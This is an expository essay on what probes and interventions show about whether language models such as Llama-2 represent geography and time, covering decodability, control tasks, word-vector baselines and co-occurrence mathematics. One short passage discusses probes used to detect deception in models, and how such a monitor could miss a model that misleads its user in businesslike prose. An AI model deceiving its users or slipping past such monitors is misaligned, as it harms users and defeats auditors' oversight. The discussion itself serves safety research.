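# What grounds the claim that a neural network's representations refer to space or to the state of a world

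## What is claimed when a network is said to represent space or a world state?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple arithmetic steps. An automatic procedure called training, rather than an engineer, chooses the settings for those steps, adjusting them a little at a time until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. Researchers who have looked inside trained networks say that some have learned more than how to do their task. A model trained only on text appears to hold a map of the Earth, and one trained on moves from the board game Othello appears to hold the position of the discs. The position of the discs is an example of a *world state*, the condition at a given moment of the system that produces the data.

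*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), a well-known report on geography, uses the disputed word "represent" in its title. The word might mean that a statistician can recover coordinates from the network's internal numbers, that the network itself uses those coordinates, or that something in the network is about a city in the way a dot on a map is. Evidence for one of these readings may not establish the others.

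### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its settings are then adjusted slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The Llama-2 models, which Gurnee and Tegmark mainly studied, were trained this way on about two trillion tokens, without being shown any drawn maps.

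The computation runs in stages, or layers. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token has a running list of numbers that every layer adds to. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, write the update as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ. The attention term (Attn) adds information from other tokens in the text. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) term takes h′_ℓ, the list after the attention term has been added, and transforms it at each position separately. The list at one layer for one input is called an *activation*. In the Llama-2 models, an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 unlabeled entries.

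A *probe* is a simple function that a researcher fits to predict a chosen property from activations. For latitude, the researcher collects the activations h for each of thousands of place names, looks up the true latitudes, and finds the weights w and the constant b for which w·h + b comes closest to them. If the probe also predicts latitude well for names that weren't used in the fitting, latitude is *decodable*. The researcher supplies the latitudes in degrees, and the network supplies only activations from which a weighted sum can approximate them.

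Suppose a language model receives the word "Lyon". A researcher records the activation at a middle layer, and a probe fitted on other places maps it to roughly 46° north, 5° east, which is within about thirty kilometres of the French city.

In an *intervention*, a researcher changes an activation while the network runs and observes the effect on the output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains one kind with capital cities. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", but partway through replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the first run. If the model now outputs "Paris", the replaced activation held something the answer depends on. Other interventions delete a direction from the activation or shift the activation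 along one.

### What the Lyon activation could be about

Philosophers distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the thing that does the representing, from its *content*, what it represents. On a paper map, the vehicle is a printed dot, and the content is that a certain city lies at a certain spot. In a network, the vehicle would be an activation or a direction in activation space. Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples in which a feature is a direction in activation space in one sentence and a dog's snout in another. With Lyon, it is easy to mistake finding the direction and the layer for finding out what they represent.

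But 46 and 5 are compatible with at least three contents.

- **The place's position.** This is what the word "map" suggests.
- **Its country.** Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility against their own result. Suppose the model only marks each place name with a country. A probe could then give each country's mark a weight equal to that country's average latitude, and add up. Every French town would land in the middle of France, near 46.5° north and 2.5° east, which for Lyon is almost the right latitude. The geometry would all be in the probe.
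- **The words that occur near its name.** Writers mention Lyon alongside the Rhône, Grenoble and Saint-Étienne. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn…*, keep the world strictly apart from the data that people gather about it, and they point out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. An activation that tracked only such patterns in text could still satisfy the probe.

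On all three options, the activation represents something, but a successful probe does not establish even that. One thing *carries information* about another when knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. A tree's growth rings carry information about its age. The philosopher Lean, in *Ideal Observations*, notes that this is apparently information only for observers; the tree does not use it. Lean finds broad but far from universal agreement that information in the fuller sense is something a system uses for some purpose. Millière and Buckner give the example of block letters thrown into a pond: a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, yet the pond represents nothing.

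Representations can also be wrong. In *The Metaphysics of Information*, the philosopher Dretske holds that a false representation is still a representation, whereas false information is not information at all. So anyone who says a network represents where Lyon is should be able to say what would count as the network getting Lyon's location wrong.

That depends on *reference*, the relation between a vehicle and the particular thing in the world that it is about. Dretske's example is again a tree. Two stumps with forty rings each can be indistinguishable, yet each stump's rings carry information about the age of its own tree. You can't tell which tree is which by studying the rings more closely. There is also a town called Lyon in Mississippi, at about 34° north and 91° west. If the probe had returned those figures, we couldn't tell from them alone whether the model had misplaced the French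 city or correctly placed the American town.

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

Someone who writes that a network represents the location of Lyon could be making any of these claims:

1. The coordinates are decodable from the activation.
2. The network uses them in producing its output.
3. The network applies them to new tasks, beyond those on which researchers found them.
4. The activation refers to the city of Lyon.

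Each claim commits an author to more than the one above it, but the field's vocabulary does not distinguish them consistently. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses "representation" for the weakest of six grades of claim, which requires only that some decoder does better with the activation than a stated predictor does without it. Mainstream philosophical theories, as Millière and Buckner summarise them, also require that the activation influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task and that the network be capable of misrepresenting the property. "Encode" is used inconsistently too. Barez and colleagues accept "P is encoded" on the evidence of a probe, whereas *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reserves the phrase for information that the model uses. In *Use and usability*, a joint work by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists,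 Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) do not favour one usage. They sort existing usage into representations as information, as usable and as used, and hold that each suits different research. That seems fair, provided authors say which one they mean.

**Decodability** requires a probe that succeeds on examples it was not fitted to. It also requires a control, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a lot by chance. One common control assigns random labels to the inputs and scores the same kind of probe on them. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that output actions, adds a stricter requirement that the same probe keep working, without refitting, when the inputs are altered in ways that change the property. For Lyon, one could put the name in a sentence about the Mississippi Delta and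 check whether the probe's predicted location moves to America.

Showing **use** requires an intervention that changes the output in the right way. Suppose a researcher shifts the activation for "Lyon" until the probe's output is 60° north, 25° east, which is Helsinki, and then has the model estimate the distance to Paris. If the model uses position, its estimate should move towards Helsinki's distance from Paris, while its answer about Lyon's football club should stay the same. An unspecific change is much weaker evidence, because damage to an activation can disturb many outputs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. No change is ambiguous too, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere and use that instead.

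A network can use information that probes largely fail to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes activations in object-counting image models that alter the count when a researcher swaps them, although probes recover little of the count from them. The list therefore ranks the claims by ambition, and a later claim can be true of a network when an earlier one is not.

Testing **application to new tasks** requires a different task from the one used to find the coordinates. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, which is to move an activation from one prompt into a matched prompt that requires a different computation, and check whether the answer shifts towards the source by more than it does under matched controls. Coordinates found through questions about distance should then also affect the network's answers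 about which of two cities lies further east, or where the sun sets first. This claim is separate from the claims that coordinates are decodable and in use, because both could be true of a network that had one set of coordinates for distances and another for time zones. It would be a mistake to say that such a network had a single map.

Showing **reference** takes a different kind of evidence. Suppose a second network were trained on a large literature about an invented country laid out exactly like France. Its activations could match the first network's number for number, and they would then pass the same probes, interventions and changes of task, but they would not be about Lyon. The difference could lie in how each network's activations came to be connected with anything outside it. The first network's connection to Lyon presumably runs through writers who had been there or had learned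 of it from others. A claim of reference also requires a theory on which that sort of connection is enough, and philosophers disagree about which theory of reference to accept. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that some behaviour of language models depends on representations, in a sense that requires the model to use them, but stays neutral on whether these represent features of text or of the wider world.

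### Why the difference matters in practice

Developers and auditors apply the methods used to find spatial representations to properties such as malicious intent or deception, where mistakes can affect safety. They hope to detect in the activations what the output conceals. If the aim is only to raise an alarm, it may be enough that the property can be decoded. Barez and colleagues defend simple probes for this purpose, arguing that a filter has to detect a danger but need not explain it. Someone who tries to remove the behaviour by deleting the direction the probe found is also assuming that the model uses that direction to produce the behaviour, which may be false.

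Even a probe used only as an alarm has to track the right content. A probe for deception might respond to the words that usually surround deception in text. It would then flag a crime novel but miss a model misleading its user in businesslike prose. Barez and colleagues suggest that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of this work, because an auditor could examine part of a model, find nothing wrong, and declare the whole model safe.

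## What does it show that a probe can read a city's coordinates?

In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark published a map of the world made by fitting probes to the activations of Llama-2. Its dots, one for each place, formed recognisable continents. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that language models learn "literal world models". The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *muddles about models*, largely accepted the results but rejected the conclusion, because a correlation with location alone is not a model of it. In the revised version, Gurnee and Tegmark claim only "basic ingredients of a world model".

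### The map drawn from Llama-2

The main dataset holds the names of 39,585 places around the world, including towns, lakes and buildings. Gurnee and Tegmark took them from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and dropped places whose articles few people had read. Two more datasets cover the United States and New York City. The remaining three hold items with dates instead of coordinates: historical figures with their year of death; songs, films and books with their release date; and *New York Times* headlines.

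They ran each name through the models and saved every layer's activation at the name's last token. Llama-2 passes information only forwards along a text, so it can't have processed the whole name before that token.

Put the activations of n places into a matrix A, one row per place, and their true latitudes and longitudes into a matrix Y with two columns. A probe is then a matrix of weights W, and its predictions are AW. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights by ridge regression:

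Ŵ = argmin_W ( ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² ) = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit the quirks of individual places, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They then scored the probe on places they had left out of the fitting. The table gives R², the share of variance the predictions account for, at a layer 60% of the way through each model.

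| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Art and entertainment | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The number in each model's name is its parameter count in billions. Bigger models score higher on every dataset. Scores rise through the first half of the layers and then level off.

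Several checks supported Gurnee and Tegmark's claim. A more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 units, raised the score for world places by 0.02 at most, so a weighted sum recovers nearly as much as the flexible probe. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, though putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score noticeably. Probes fitted without a whole category of place still located its members fairly well.

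They also searched the MLP layers for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. Some of these neurons tracked the location of places quite well by themselves, although nobody had fitted them to coordinates. When they fixed one such neuron at zero, Llama-2-7B's predictions worsened most in text about climate, often where the next token was the code of a climate type. When they fixed another at zero, the next word was "Europe" in half of the ten worst cases. So the model uses these neurons for something geographical, but this doesn't show that it uses them as coordinates. Experiments that shift an activation from one location towards another, such as those in *More than Correlation* (2023), test that more directly.

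### What a probe can do by itself

For Llama-2-70B the probe has 8,192 weights per coordinate, so some of its success may come from the probe's own training rather than from the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control task to check for this. They worked with ELMo, an older language model, and with 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is given a randomly chosen tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. No network could have learned these tags in training, so a probe that gets them right has memorised them.

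A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the added flexibility barely helped on the real tags but made the probe much better at learning random ones. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to ten units, the probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 80.6% on the random ones.

If a network gives different words different activations, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can attach any label to any word, even if the network has learned nothing. Hewitt and Liang also probed a network whose context-processing layers had random, untrained settings, and a linear probe still got 96.3% of the real tags right. Because flexible probes can learn arbitrary labels, it matters that Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes did nearly as well as their flexible ones. Researchers still use flexible probes,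 sometimes for good reasons, but controls matter more when they do. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one on models tuned to locate places, to catch location information that a linear probe would miss.

Even an untrained network can preserve information in its input well enough for a probe to recover a map. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) took places in ten countries from Gurnee and Tegmark's data, passed them through a small network with random weights, and recovered their rough layout with a linear probe. The inputs to that network included the coordinates themselves, with noise added, whereas Llama-2 received only names. The demonstration therefore doesn't explain how a network could get from the name "Lyon" to a latitude of 46° north.

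Control tasks are less informative for places than for tagging. In tagging, the same words appear in the fitting and test data, so a probe can do well on the control by memorising random labels. With places, the test names are new, and memorising random coordinates for Lyon doesn't help a probe predict the ones assigned to Grenoble. Almost any real success will therefore beat the control. Beating it also doesn't rule out the possibility that the model encodes only the country and the probe supplies the geometry, because such a probe relies on a real regularity and will also work on new French towns.

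Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that, in terms of information, a probe that learns the task is no different from a probe that finds the answer in the activations. Processing the input also cannot add information about the property being probed. If S is the input, f(S) the activation and T the property, then I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Anyone with an atlas can get Lyon's latitude from its name, so on this measure the activation contains no information about latitude beyond what the name already contains.

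Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that this measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the plain text does, but only the plain text is of much use to someone without the key. The measure should instead be how much a limited reader, such as a linear probe, can extract from the activations beyond what it could extract from some simpler source. On this view, a probe's score means little unless the simpler source is specified and scored too.

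The simplest source is spelling. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, counted the two-, three- and four-letter sequences in each of Gurnee and Tegmark's place names and predicted coordinates from the counts alone, with no language model involved. R² for world places was 0.61. Some of this is unsurprising, since about a quarter of the names include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg then asks what share of the remaining distance to a perfect score the published probes cover:

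(R² of the probe − R² from spelling) / (1 − R² from spelling)

For Llama-2-7B this is (0.88 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.7, so spelling cannot account for the world map. But for New York, spelling reaches 0.33, compared with 0.22 for Llama-2-7B and 0.36 for Llama-2-70B. Gurnee and Tegmark took the larger model's better score to suggest that big enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. That score doesn't support the idea, because borough names and street numbers in the strings would produce about the same result.

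### The same probe on word vectors

A stronger baseline is the *static embedding*, a list of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. "Lyon" gets the same list in every sentence, and no network processes the name.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, had already compared static word vectors with language models on 3,527 cities of at least 100,000 inhabitants. They fitted linear probes to Word2Vec vectors and to the activations of five language models, which they fed short sentences such as "She moved to X". As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities. The probe on Word2Vec cut the control's error by 50%, and the probes on the language models cut it by between 36% (GPT-2) and 56% (the larger version of BERT). None was accurate, with average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres.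 Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the poor results to the models' small size, since the largest had about 345 million parameters. They did not test static vectors on their own data.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated an earlier probing study with the same world places, the same division into fitting and test items and the same ridge regression, but replaced the network's activations with word vectors. For a name of several words, he averaged the words' vectors. R² was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText, three widely used sets of vectors. He also looked for what the probe might be picking up, and found that the names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to words like "ucla" and "purdue". A separate literature on text examines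 why word patterns line up with geography.

So vectors that no network has processed in context account for over half of the variance, and Llama-2 for nearly nine tenths. Part of the difference is that an averaged vector can't distinguish places that share a name. San José, the capital of Costa Rica, gets the same vector as any other San José. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to the article and from the articles linked with it. These vectors are also static, but each belongs to one place. The next table compares the sources on the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. Pythia-2.8B is an open language model trained on about a seventh as much text as Llama-2.

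| What the probe receives | R² (latitude / longitude) | Order within countries, r | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

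A probe trained on a fixed vector for the right place matches the R² of one trained on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and comes within about 0.11 of one trained on Llama-2-7B. The gap is smaller for historical figures, where R² is 0.80 with fixed vectors and 0.82 with Llama-2-7B.

### How far the country alone will take you

The numbers in the column for order within countries are much lower than the R² beside them. To see why, suppose we have six cities in three countries, with latitudes rounded to whole degrees and south as negative. We predict that each city's latitude is the mean for its country.

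| City | True latitude | Country mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lille | 51 | 47 | 4 |
| Marseille | 43 | 47 | −4 |
| Hanoi | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 11 | 16 | −5 |
| Auckland | −37 | −39 | 2 |
| Wellington | −41 | −39 | −2 |

The squared errors add up to 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 4 + 4 = 90. The mean of all six latitudes is 8, and the squared distances from it add up to 7,678. That gives

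R² = 1 − 90 / 7,678 ≈ 0.99

These predictions don't show whether Lille lies north or south of Marseille. If they were instead 46 for Lille and 48 for Marseille, 15 for Hanoi and 17 for Ho Chi Minh City, and −40 for Auckland and −38 for Wellington, every pair would be in the wrong order, but the squared errors would total 140 and R² would still be 0.98. Distances between countries are so much larger than distances inside them that R² is barely affected by where the predictions place cities within a country.

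The same holds for the real data. Barenholtz built an oracle, a reference predictor that is given each test place's true country and returns the average position of that country's places in the fitting set. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, while Llama-2-70B's published score is 0.91. A score in this range can't rule out the alternative that Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised, that the model holds nothing finer than country membership.

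To test whether the probe captures more than a place's country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's mean from both the predicted and the true coordinates, then correlated the remainders. A correlation r of 1 would mean that the probe lays out places within countries perfectly in proportion, and 0 that it gives no indication of their order. For Llama-2-7B, r was 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude. In another test, over a slightly larger set of places, he replaced each of the probe's predictions for that model with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removed all detail within countries, yet R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Dates follow the same pattern. An oracle given only the century of a person's death reaches an R² of 1.00 to two decimals, while r within a century is no higher than 0.14 for any source.

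### What Llama-2 has that the vectors lack

Llama-2 still differs from a table of word vectors. Its median error is 758 kilometres, against 2,448 for the vectors of identified places. Pythia's R² is about the same as those vectors', but its median error is half as large. R² adds up squared errors, so a minority of names placed on the wrong continent can dominate it, while the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst half is. Apparently Pythia places most names much more closely than the vectors do but makes some very large mistakes. Even Llama-2's median error is large, since guessing the middle of France would give a smaller error for any city in the mainland.

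The static vectors also had two advantages. Somebody had already matched each name to its Wikipedia article, whereas a language model has to identify the place from the name alone, and the vectors came from Wikipedia, as did the list of places. Barenholtz acknowledges this, and treats the vectors as proof that fixed associations can account for most of the probe's accuracy once the right place has been identified, not as a fair competitor to the language model. The layers of Llama-2 evidently contribute something. When he averaged the model's initial vectors, before any layer had processed them, R² was only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about what ordinary static vectors achieve. The increase from there to 0.88 comes from the layers' computation on the name.

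The best evidence that Llama-2's activations encode location more finely than by country comes from Barenholtz's own controls. He removed everything from the activations that a linear function of the country could predict, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. R² fell to 0.01, but the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. This is plausibly because the original probe mostly fitted the large differences between countries, at the expense of the smaller ones within them. R² could stay low despite the higher correlation because only 4% of the total variance in latitude lies within countries. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% (0.55 squared) of that 4%, so it could add at most about 0.01 to R².

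Word associations also contain some of that ordering. When Barenholtz also removed whatever GloVe vectors could predict beyond country membership, the correlations dropped to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing an equal amount of variance at random barely changed them. The remaining correlations are consistent with a map, but also with labels for provinces and regions, or with richer associations than GloVe can store. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding accuracy and success on new names don't establish that language models have internal models of the world, not that they lack them.

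### Leaving out a country or a continent

If a probe has only learned one position for each country, it should fail on a country that was left out when it was fitted. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark measured how often other places' predictions landed closer to a place's true location than its own prediction did. Chance would give 50%. For Llama-2-70B, the figure was 7% in the ordinary test and 16% when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put places in these countries in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned a layout of its own and that the probe memorises the conversion into degrees. They also conceded that the result could come from features that mark which regions a place belongs to, at several geographic levels. For example, a feature for southern Europe could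 lead the probe to put Portugal near Spain even if Portugal was left out of the fitting.

Barenholtz left out whole continents, so that the probes could not rely on nearby cities. R² was then negative for every source, which means that guessing the average of the true coordinates would have been more accurate. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas left out, its median error in longitude was 152 degrees, out of a possible 180.

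This is a serious problem for the view that latitude and longitude lie along two fixed directions in the activations that work the same everywhere, but less so for the broader idea that the network has a map. Longitude is hard to extrapolate because 179° east and 179° west are close together on the ground but at opposite ends of the scale. A network that stored positions on a globe, in its own coordinates, could also fail Barenholtz's test. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Modell's probe jointly learns its weights and which functions of position to predict. On Gurnee and Tegmark's data, it found functions that Llama-2-7B represents more precisely than latitude and longitude.

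Barenholtz suggests a more decisive test, using items whose described location differs from what their names and usual neighbours would lead you to expect. A sentence might put an invented town called Saint-Aubin on the coast of Chile. A probe that moved the town to South America would be responding to what the sentence states, despite the name's French associations. But the word "Chile" has associations too, so the sentence would have to give the location indirectly, for instance by distance and bearing from somewhere else. His comparisons also include no model larger than Llama-2-7B, and he notes that much larger models may encode more than coarse sorting or do better with a missing continent.

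## Why does ordinary text contain a map?

A probe on fixed word vectors can explain half or more of the variance in the locations of places, so a good part of the map must already be in ordinary text. Psychologists found evidence of this long before large language models existed. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to estimate the positions of 50 large US cities from ordinary news text.

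The study sampled three newspapers from the mid-1990s and counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph. Latent semantic analysis compressed the counts into a list of 300 numbers per word, so that words from similar paragraphs got similar lists. A second program then laid the 50 city names out on a plane, placing names with similar lists close together, and neither step used the cities' geographic coordinates.

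They shifted, rotated and scaled one map to fit the other, then correlated the layout with the real map. The correlation was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. The averaged maps of 28 students in Memphis, who marked the cities on a blank sheet, scored 0.56, although the students did much better when latitude and longitude were scored separately.

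News stories often open with a city and its state, so the word "Tennessee" alone might have placed Memphis and Nashville close together. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the exercise using raw counts of how often two city names occurred within five words of each other in a trillion-word collection, and still got a score of 0.32. Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, later raised the score above 0.6 for all three newspapers by adjusting the settings. They relate the effect to the geographer Tobler's "first law", that near things are more related than distant ones.

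A layout of this kind is only relative. As Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge, their method can't distinguish the true map from one with north and south reversed. Turning the layout into degrees requires some known positions. For each of the 50 cities, Recchia and Louwerse searched 1,283 places with known coordinates for those whose names were most strongly associated with it. They dropped the outliers and averaged the coordinates of the rest, which raised r to between 0.78 and 0.91. Researchers also supply known positions when they fit a probe to thousands of true latitudes.

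The map could come from the meaning of sentences about places or merely from how often place names occur together. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, tested these separately with artificial texts about 20 invented cities. Each text consisted of 10,000 true statements, such as "A is north of B" or "A is near to B". In half of the texts every pair of cities appeared equally often, and in the other half nearby pairs appeared more often. The researchers ran four standard methods on three maps and two kinds of statement, for a total of 24 attempts in each condition. When nearby pairs were more frequent, 23 attempts matched the map significantly better than chance. When all pairs were equally frequent, only two did, although a reader could have drawn a rough map from the statements about direction. A fifth program, which stored whole statements and compared them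 only when queried, recovered the maps even when all pairs were equally frequent. So sentences about direction are usable, but the standard methods depend almost entirely on frequency.

### From counts to coordinates

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work out mathematically how such frequencies turn into shapes. They start from two probabilities. P_i is how often word i occurs, and P_ij is how often words i and j occur near each other, which in their experiments means within 16 words. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures the departure from that:

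M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The entry M_ij is always between −2 and 2. It is 0 for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. A pair that occurs together twice as often as chance would predict has an entry of (2 − 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67, which is close to the natural logarithm of 2. In general, M_ij is close to log(P_ij / P_i P_j), which linguists call pointwise mutual information.

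Programs such as Word2Vec, in effect, look for word vectors whose dot products reproduce M. (A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results.) With 25,000 words and far fewer numbers per word, no set of vectors can reproduce every entry. The best compromise uses the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list v, here with one number per word, that M only rescales: Mv = λv. The factor λ is its eigenvalue, and a large one marks a pattern that accounts for much of the matrix. If φ_μ is the μ-th eigenvector, scaled to length 1, then the μ-th coordinate of word i is

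W_iμ = φ_μ(i) · √|λ_μ|

Now comes the assumption about language. Give each word in some family, such as the months, a position x_i, and suppose that

P_ij = P_i P_j · C̃(distance between x_i and x_j)

The function C̃ depends only on the distance, so M_ij does too. For instance, the co-occurrence of April and June should exceed chance by as much as that of September and November. Karkada and colleagues tested this on the months and years mentioned in English Wikipedia. For both, the excess depended mostly on the interval and faded roughly exponentially as the interval grew.

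The assumption fixes the eigenvectors. Let the words sit at equal steps around a ring, write C(a) for the entry of M between words a distance a apart, and try the list v(x) = cos(kx), with k chosen so that a whole number of waves fits the ring. Multiplying by M gives

Σ_a C(a) cos(k(x + a)) = cos(kx) · Σ_a C(a) cos(ka) − sin(kx) · Σ_a C(a) sin(ka)

The last sum is zero because C is the same in both directions and the sine changes sign. That leaves the original cosine multiplied by a number, so the cosine is an eigenvector. The same calculation works for sin(kx), with the same eigenvalue. The coordinates of the word vectors are therefore sines and cosines of position, even though the program that produced them received only counts.

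### Four places on a ring

In a small example, places A, B, C and D lie in that order around a ring. The entry of M is 1 for a place with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for opposite places. This means that neighbours occur together about 1.67 times as often as they would by chance, and opposite places about 1.22 times as often.

| M | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
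| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

At a quarter-turn per step, the cosine takes the values (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying the first row of M by this list gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the second gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the third 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the fourth 0. The result is 0.8 times the list, so the eigenvalue is 0.8. The full set is:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
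|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 |

To get the coordinates, scale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first gives every place the same coordinate, 0.74. Centring, which means subtracting the average vector, turns that into 0 and leaves the other three coordinates as they were:

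| Place | Cosine | Sine | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| B | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| C | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| D | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The cosine and sine columns put the places at the corners of a square, in the right order. The third column slightly lifts two opposite corners and lowers the other two. Before centring, the dot product of A and B is 0.55 + 0 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.5, which matches the entry in the matrix.

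The cosine and sine have the same eigenvalue, so we could turn the square by any angle, or flip it over, and the vectors would reproduce M equally well. This means we can't tell from the counts which corner is north. The same limit applied to Louwerse and Zwaan's cities.

### Months, years and degrees of latitude

The months form a ring because January follows December. Their leading pair of waves completes one cycle a year, and plotting the cosine against the sine gives a circle. The next pair, which is smaller, completes two cycles a year and bends the circle into a saddle, much as the third coordinate bent the square. Karkada and colleagues find that when co-occurrence fades exponentially, the size of the n-th pair is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence fades, so slow waves are always larger than fast ones.

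Because years don't wrap around, they trace an open curve. The first component is low for early years and high for late ones, and the second is high for middle years and low at both ends, which bends the curve. The faster waves add ripples to it.

The same waves explain why a weighted sum can recover a date or a latitude. With enough waves of different lengths, you can build a good approximation to a straight line. For a position x between −1 and 1, the best sum of waves that fit the interval begins

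x ≈ (2/π) · (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

One wave accounts for 61% of the variance in x, three for 83% and ten for 94%. A linear probe only has to find the weights on the waves. Latitude and longitude can be built the same way from waves that run across a surface, though this takes more waves. Karkada and colleagues prove that with r components the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r along a line and 1/√r on a surface. Probes fail on continents left out of the fitting, perhaps partly because weights that make the waves add up to a straight line over one region may not do so over another.

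The evidence for geography is thinner than for time. Karkada and colleagues computed the leading patterns for the 48 contiguous US states from a matrix that depended only on distance. They compared these with the patterns in word vectors, in a model that turns whole texts into vectors, and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. All the patterns varied slowly across the country, and they matched well by eye. But the researchers also chose the two settings of their distance formula by eye, and they left out Gemma's first component because it mostly reflected whether a state's name took two tokens. When places are in different countries, distance is also unlikely to be the only thing that affects how often texts mention them together. Writers in English may well mention Lille with Lyon more often than with Ghent, although Ghent is much closer. That would fit Barenholtz's finding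 that probes are far better at sorting places by country than at ordering them within one.

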